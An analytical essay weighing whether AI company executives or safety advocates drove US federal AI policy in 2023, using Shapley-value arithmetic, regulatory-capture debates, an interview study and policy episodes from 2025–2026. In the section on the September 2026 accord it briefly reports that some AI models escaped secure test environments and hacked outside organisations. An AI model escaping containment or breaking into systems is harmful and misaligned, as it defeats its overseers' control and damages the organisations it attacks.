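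The two values add up to 0.6, so no credit is lost or counted twice. The losses of 0.2 and 0.1, not these values, are still the right figures for predicting what would happen if one group disappeared, provided that each group would have behaved the same way without the other.

That condition fails if advocates act through executives. Suppose that, without the advocates, the executives would have pressed for action only half the time. The chance of action without advocates is then an average of 0.7, when the executives press anyway, and 0.2, when they do not:

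(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45

Removing the advocates now lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.45, so their effect rises from 0.1 to 0.35. Of this, 0.1 comes from their direct pressure on officials and 0.25 from their influence on the executives. The executives' effect is still 0.2, so the advocates are now the more important cause. The ranking by Shapley value also reverses, with 0.225 for the executives and 0.375 for the advocates.

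An observer in 2023 would have seen the same things under this assumption. Both groups would still have pressed for action, and the chance of success would still have been 0.8. The ranking depends on how the executives would have behaved if nobody had made them worry about AI. Lists of meetings and comparisons of texts can't show that directly. Altman's 2015 drafts or Karnofsky's records from OpenAI's board might help more than anything from the White House.

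If the groups made each other credible, the losses from removing each one would instead add up to more than their joint effect. Suppose either group alone would have raised the chance only from 0.2 to 0.3, while both together would have raised it to 0.8. Removing either one would then lower the chance by 0.5. The two losses add up to 1.0, more than the 0.6 that the groups achieve together, because each loss includes the benefit of their cooperation. Each group could then truthfully claim that the chance would have risen little without it.

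If officials were mainly responding to the models themselves, the chance of federal action without either group might be 0.7 instead of 0.2. The executives and advocates together would then have added only 0.1, however that was divided between them.

### The regulatory capture argument

Critics of the companies explain the overlap by saying that executives used the fear that advocates raised to win rules that would keep out competitors. In their view, the advocates were useful because they were sincere.

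In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist, divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thought some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to worry about AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking law of 2010, after which the largest banks grew even larger.

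Andreessen had interests of his own, since his firm invested in start-ups and he sat on the board of Meta, which released the weights of some of its models. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, asked the firm which big companies he meant, but a spokesperson declined to give examples. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that industry can also complain about capture to avoid regulation altogether. This tactic may work best on the people most suspicious of large companies.

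Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had no company to protect, made a similar argument. She told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. She feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring this about by pushing for licences, while drawing attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. On her account, the advocates could help OpenAI or Anthropic without intending to.

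Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones, because the smaller companies were building less dangerous systems. He and Raji were probably thinking of different competitors. A threshold would have helped a start-up making an app for dentists by exempting it, but a start-up hoping to overtake OpenAI would have needed a licence just as it became a serious rival. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also covered models for high-risk uses, even weak ones, so Levine's defence does not apply to that part.

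*Law Proofing the Future* identifies three conditions that encourage regulatory capture: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three were present in frontier AI in 2023, which is a reason to think capture was likely. Officials who understood little about frontier models naturally turned to the people building them for information.

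The industry's history is evidence against the charge that executives sought regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules for that purpose in recent decades, although they have often exploited existing ones. It sees a greater risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, might persuade a central regulator to protect their jobs. Altman, who recommended licences for the most capable systems, said he opposed regulatory capture, as Fortune (2023) reported. His denial is weak evidence because he was accused of seeking capture, but his proposed threshold would have exempted most smaller companies.

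### What policy experts thought

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who worked on AI policy how industry was trying to influence it. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone does not meet this definition, since companies sometimes give good advice, and neither does a bad policy that industry did not cause.

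The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The anonymous interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Three interviews were with people from EU civil society and one was with a British expert. The other 13 were with experts in government, research and civil society whom the researchers did not list as European. The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

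| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information about AI systems | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for executives' status or expertise | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, nearly the opposite of Andreessen's fear. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One of them doubted that regulatory barriers mattered, because training a model might cost a billion dollars and that alone would keep most competitors out. Another thought AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products had not succeeded commercially. But one interviewee suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing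 practices into law, which would cost them little and force rivals to catch up.

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The study has clear limits. Its sample of seventeen interviews is small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. They did not contact anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose models, so the interviews show only what outsiders thought companies were doing. Giving interviewees a list of channels may also have reminded them of some they would not otherwise have mentioned. Wei held a fellowship at RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

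Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the 2023 licensing proposal was not regulatory capture, because Congress never adopted it. The July commitments are a more plausible case. Experts worried that companies' promises and safety policies, in one interviewee's words, "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". But the commitments would count as capture only if the public would have been better off with no agreement.

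The study also changes what the overlap between the groups means. If the main danger is that companies will obtain weak rules, advocates who demand strict ones are an obstacle to regulatory capture, and their friendships with executives matter mainly if they lead the advocates to ask for weaker rules.

### Fears that came before the products

Some critics suspected that executives talked about extinction to advertise their products. In 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy, according to Government Technology. On this view, saying that a technology might end the world makes it sound powerful, and customers may want to buy it.

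But several leaders of AI companies had these fears before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, as NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported. That year he also gave LessWrong his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He later told TIME that many people found such possibilities "completely bonkers" when he used to raise them. When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI. Altman published his warnings in 2015, and Amodei had read the drafts.

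This early evidence rules out the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which executives invented the danger after ChatGPT made them famous. It is weaker evidence against the theory that they later found the danger useful. Legg had a company in 2011, though not a popular product, and Altman was investing in start-ups when he called for regulation in 2015. He wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and within a year he had helped to found a company whose leaders saw themselves as the good guys. An executive who believes his company is the safest can have both selfish and unselfish reasons to support a rule that favours it.

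Executives' statements about specific rules are therefore better evidence of their motives than how long they had been afraid of AI. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was one of the companies most likely to get a licence, and its leaders had closer ties to the safety advocates than Altman did.

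## What happened when companies and advocates wanted different things?

Clark's opposition to licensing had little effect in 2023, because Congress was not close to adopting a licensing system. Over the next three years, executives and safety advocates disagreed about plans that officials were ready to carry out, and these disagreements are a rough test of why officials acted in 2023. If they acted because the leading companies supported action, federal policy should have weakened once the companies withdrew their support, even while advocates kept pressing. Some action should have survived if advocates had influence of their own.

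| Episode | What companies wanted | What advocates wanted | Other pressures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's second Senate testimony, May 2025 | Light rules, and more chips and energy | Binding safety rules | Competition with China, and a new president hostile to Biden's order | No new federal duties |
| Proposed ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | One national standard | Freedom for states to regulate | States defending their own powers | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
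| Order on testing new models, May–June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it, and others wanted a shorter review | Government testing and approval before release | A model that was very good at hacking, and worried banks | Trump postponed the order, then signed a milder one 12 days later |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stressed each company's own responsibility | Binding government oversight | AI models that had broken into outside organisations, and an approaching election | Six companies signed a voluntary accord |

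### Altman's second testimony

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in Congress for the first time since asking senators for a licensing agency. This time he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025). He hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. Instead he told the senators that "infrastructure is destiny" and talked about chips, energy and data centres.

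OpenAI had changed in the meantime. Goldman noted that about half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by summer 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. The senators' focus had changed too. In 2023 Blumenthal had invited Altman because he talked about the dangers of AI. The senators called the 2025 hearing to discuss how to beat China in AI, and the other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Some of the difference between the two testimonies therefore reflects what senators wanted to hear.

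Federal policy had already weakened when Altman spoke, because Trump had revoked Biden's executive order more than three months earlier. OpenAI may have privately dropped its support for strict rules before then, but Trump's campaign promise to revoke the order is enough to explain why he did. Altman's change of mind did not deprive the country of a licensing law either, since Congress had not passed one when he asked for it. The episode is good evidence that his support for licensing was fragile, but it is almost no evidence of how much that support mattered in 2023.

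Technology companies then lost a fight in Congress. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration followed it with a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, but none of the three was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

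State governments had their own reasons to oppose the ban, so safety advocates can't take credit for the vote. The vote shows that the industry could be on good terms with a president and still lose badly in the Senate.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was good at finding security flaws in software, and strictly limited who could use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026). Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies could let national security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The testing was originally going to be compulsory, according to Engadget's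 *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, but officials made it voluntary before Trump was due to sign the order.

Companies were divided over the executive order on AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they were in favour of it. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies wanted the government to have about 14 days instead of 90.

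Advocates wanted more than the draft offered. In the week of the planned signing, over 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models before their release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. The supporters were asking for something close to the licensing that Altman had proposed in 2023.

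Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already travelling to Washington. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks had earlier signalled that he could accept the order, but he now told Trump that voluntary tests might turn into licensing in practice and that a later president could make them compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to lose the American lead over China.

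The calls probably mattered, given their timing. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post and Politico, but Trump's own explanation closely matched the callers' reported objections.

The companies were divided over the order, so it is misleading to say that "the companies" stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most reason to expect a government review of their next models, had supported it. Two executives from rival companies and a former official persuaded the president to overrule them and postpone it. The postponement counts against any judgement about 2023 that assumes officials act when OpenAI and Anthropic approve.

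### What survived in June

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, in private this time, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two main things:

- develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that the director of the National Security Agency could decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models"
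- design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

Much of the May draft survived in the June order. The draft had also included classified tests by the National Security Agency, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, and a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Trump also wrote in the June order that nobody could use its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so this was not a concession to the callers.

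The main known change was the cut from 90 days to 30, and it may be smaller than it looks. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although several news organisations described them as ending at the model's general release. If those partners received a model 60 days before its general release, the government could still see it 90 days before that release.

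Biden's order had required developers to report their test results, while Trump's new order only invited them to take part in government testing. But an agency that receives the model itself can find things that a company's report leaves out. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier evaluations had involved a lot of "hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to do the testing itself. Trump also replaced Biden's computing-power threshold with one based on what a model can do. Altman had told Senator Ossoff in 2023 that he would prefer such a threshold, but officials worried about hacking had an obvious reason of their own to choose it.

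Company objections delayed the order and probably weakened it, but some action survived. This seems to fit the prediction that advocates have influence of their own. The day after Trump postponed the order, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. Michael Kleinman, who led the institute's work on US policy, told Kahn that pressure for action would keep building. One official dismissed the whole plan to Axios as something "doomers" wanted, which at least suggests that people in the administration associated the plan with the advocates.

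Mythos better explains why the order survived. The Treasury and the National Security Agency wanted to protect banks and government computers from a model that already existed, and the June order dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity. Trump did not order tests for self-copying or loss of control, the dangers that most worried Bengio and Russell in 2023.

Officials were also willing to restrict a company against its wishes. Before the June order, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports cited by Kahn. He called this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government did not examine its release as closely. If officials can restrict a company when they see a threat to national security, company consent matters less than one might conclude from the events of 2023.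 In 2023, though, no one had shown them a model that dangerous.

### The accord of September 2026

Companies and advocates came closer to agreeing that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that a few of their models had escaped from secure test environments and hacked outside organisations. Officials had completed the voluntary testing framework by early August and planned to discuss it with companies at the White House on 4 August, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained that the government's reviews were inconsistent.

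In July employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They build the models but do not decide company policy, so they do not fit neatly into either group. In September Amodei publicly called for leading companies to slow down. The letter may have influenced him, or he and the employees may have been reacting to the same incidents. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. This was a partial return to Altman's 2023 position, although OpenAI also had a practical reason to want a single set of rules, because it disliked inconsistent reviews.

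The government did not adopt mandatory rules. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four promises. Each company would:

1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they did not hack into other systems
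2. have an internal team check that these controls worked
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They acknowledged only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

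In both 2023 and 2026, the head of a leading AI company or the company itself asked for binding rules, and the White House obtained voluntary promises instead. This is evidence that executives' requests do not determine the legal form of federal action. The president's own view is enough to explain the 2026 outcome. On the day of the signing, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A separate draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models had also stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

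#### Who wrote it?

A company executive, Zuckerberg, apparently wrote the first draft of the AI industry pledge. He sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the main companies could accept, and later sent other executives a draft. Huang helped persuade them to agree. This account comes from NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relied on Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Gold's account of Zuckerberg's early thinking came from one unnamed source, who may have wanted him to get the credit.

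If the account is right, the accord is an example of a company-led text, and it differs from the July 2023 commitments. It is structured like a large company's financial checks, with internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of its four promises concerns watermarking, bias or the protection of model weights. The 2023 text was longer and more varied, as one would expect if officials and several companies had added to it. The accord also took about a week, compared with eleven weeks in 2023. These differences are weak evidence against the idea that companies wrote the 2023 commitments alone, because the accord involved a different group of executives three years later, after AI models had begun to break into other people's computers.

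Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, attended the meeting but did not sign the 2026 accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Only four of the original seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed it.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They would "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The White House had set no comparable public deadlines in July 2023, so the later promises were firmer in this respect.

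### After the midterm elections

Voters may have changed the prospects for a federal law more than either group did. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that companies were already preparing for a Democratic Congress when they signed the accord. That prospect gave them a reason to show that they could regulate themselves. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills and local building projects, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

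The leading House bill soon became less attractive to the industry. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

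On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new version would also expand safety incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The technology industry had been trying to override state laws for a year, and the safety group had made its complaint in June, so the election is the best explanation for the timing.

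As introduced in July, the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The threshold outlasted both the order and Altman's support for licensing. Legislators can take a number from an official document without asking who first suggested it, so a policy's content can survive after its first supporters have lost interest or power.

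On 2 December, states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The new Congress would not meet until January.

### Why these episodes say little about 2023

Too much changed between 2023 and 2026 for a clean comparison, and the changes push in different directions.

Who was president matters most. Biden's staff were looking for ways to regulate AI, while Trump had promised to undo their work. A few phone calls might stop an order the president already doubted, but the same calls to Biden might only have changed some of the wording. Company objections would therefore probably have achieved less in 2023 than the 2026 postponement suggests.

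More capable models and real incidents gave officials a reason to act whatever the advocates did. In 2023 officials had to imagine a model that could break into secure systems, but by 2026 they had seen several do it. Less could therefore have survived on advocacy alone than the survival of the June order suggests.

The companies were also far richer than the advocates. OpenAI's yearly revenue was little more than $1 billion in late 2023. By September 2026, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. A company of that size can pay for a great deal of lobbying, although its valuation doesn't show how much it spends on it, and its investors stand to lose more if a government review delays a product.

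The industry was divided in 2026 despite having more money. In July 2023 all seven companies at the White House had accepted the same text. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported a testing plan that the heads of Meta and xAI tried to stop, and many smaller founders and investors welcomed Trump's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The advocates had changed too. Safety advocates were rare among the White House's known guests in 2023, but by 2026 some of the loudest calls for testing came from Trump's own movement.

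The later episodes should change a judgement only a little. One claim is that Biden would have done nothing comparable in 2023 without the support of the leading companies, and the rival claim is that he would have taken some similar action anyway. The likelihoods below are guesses, used to illustrate roughly how small the change should be.

| Later evidence | Likelihood if company support was needed in 2023 | Likelihood if it was not | Ratio |
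|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passed no licensing law after Altman dropped the idea | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Trump postponed an order after executives objected, then signed a milder one | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| The White House obtained a voluntary accord although OpenAI had asked for binding rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.32, which would move someone from even odds to about 57% confidence that company support was needed. Even this may be too high, because the two 2026 episodes were not fully independent, since they involved the same president and many of the same executives.

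### Blocking a policy and writing one

If the callers had permanently stopped the testing order in May 2026, that would show that some executives could block federal action, but not that executives had written the federal policies of 2023.

The same limit applies to the July 2023 commitments. Any company could refuse to sign, which helps explain why the promises were mild. It does not show who first suggested testing whether a model could copy itself, or who chose to include bias among the risks.

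The people who could block federal policy had also changed by 2026. Zuckerberg was not at the White House meeting in May 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter that spring. Neither had much to do with the early work on federal policy that year, yet three years later they helped stop an order that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Their success is a reason to ask who influenced the president in 2026, but a researcher would still need the drafts from 2023 to find out who wrote that year's policies.
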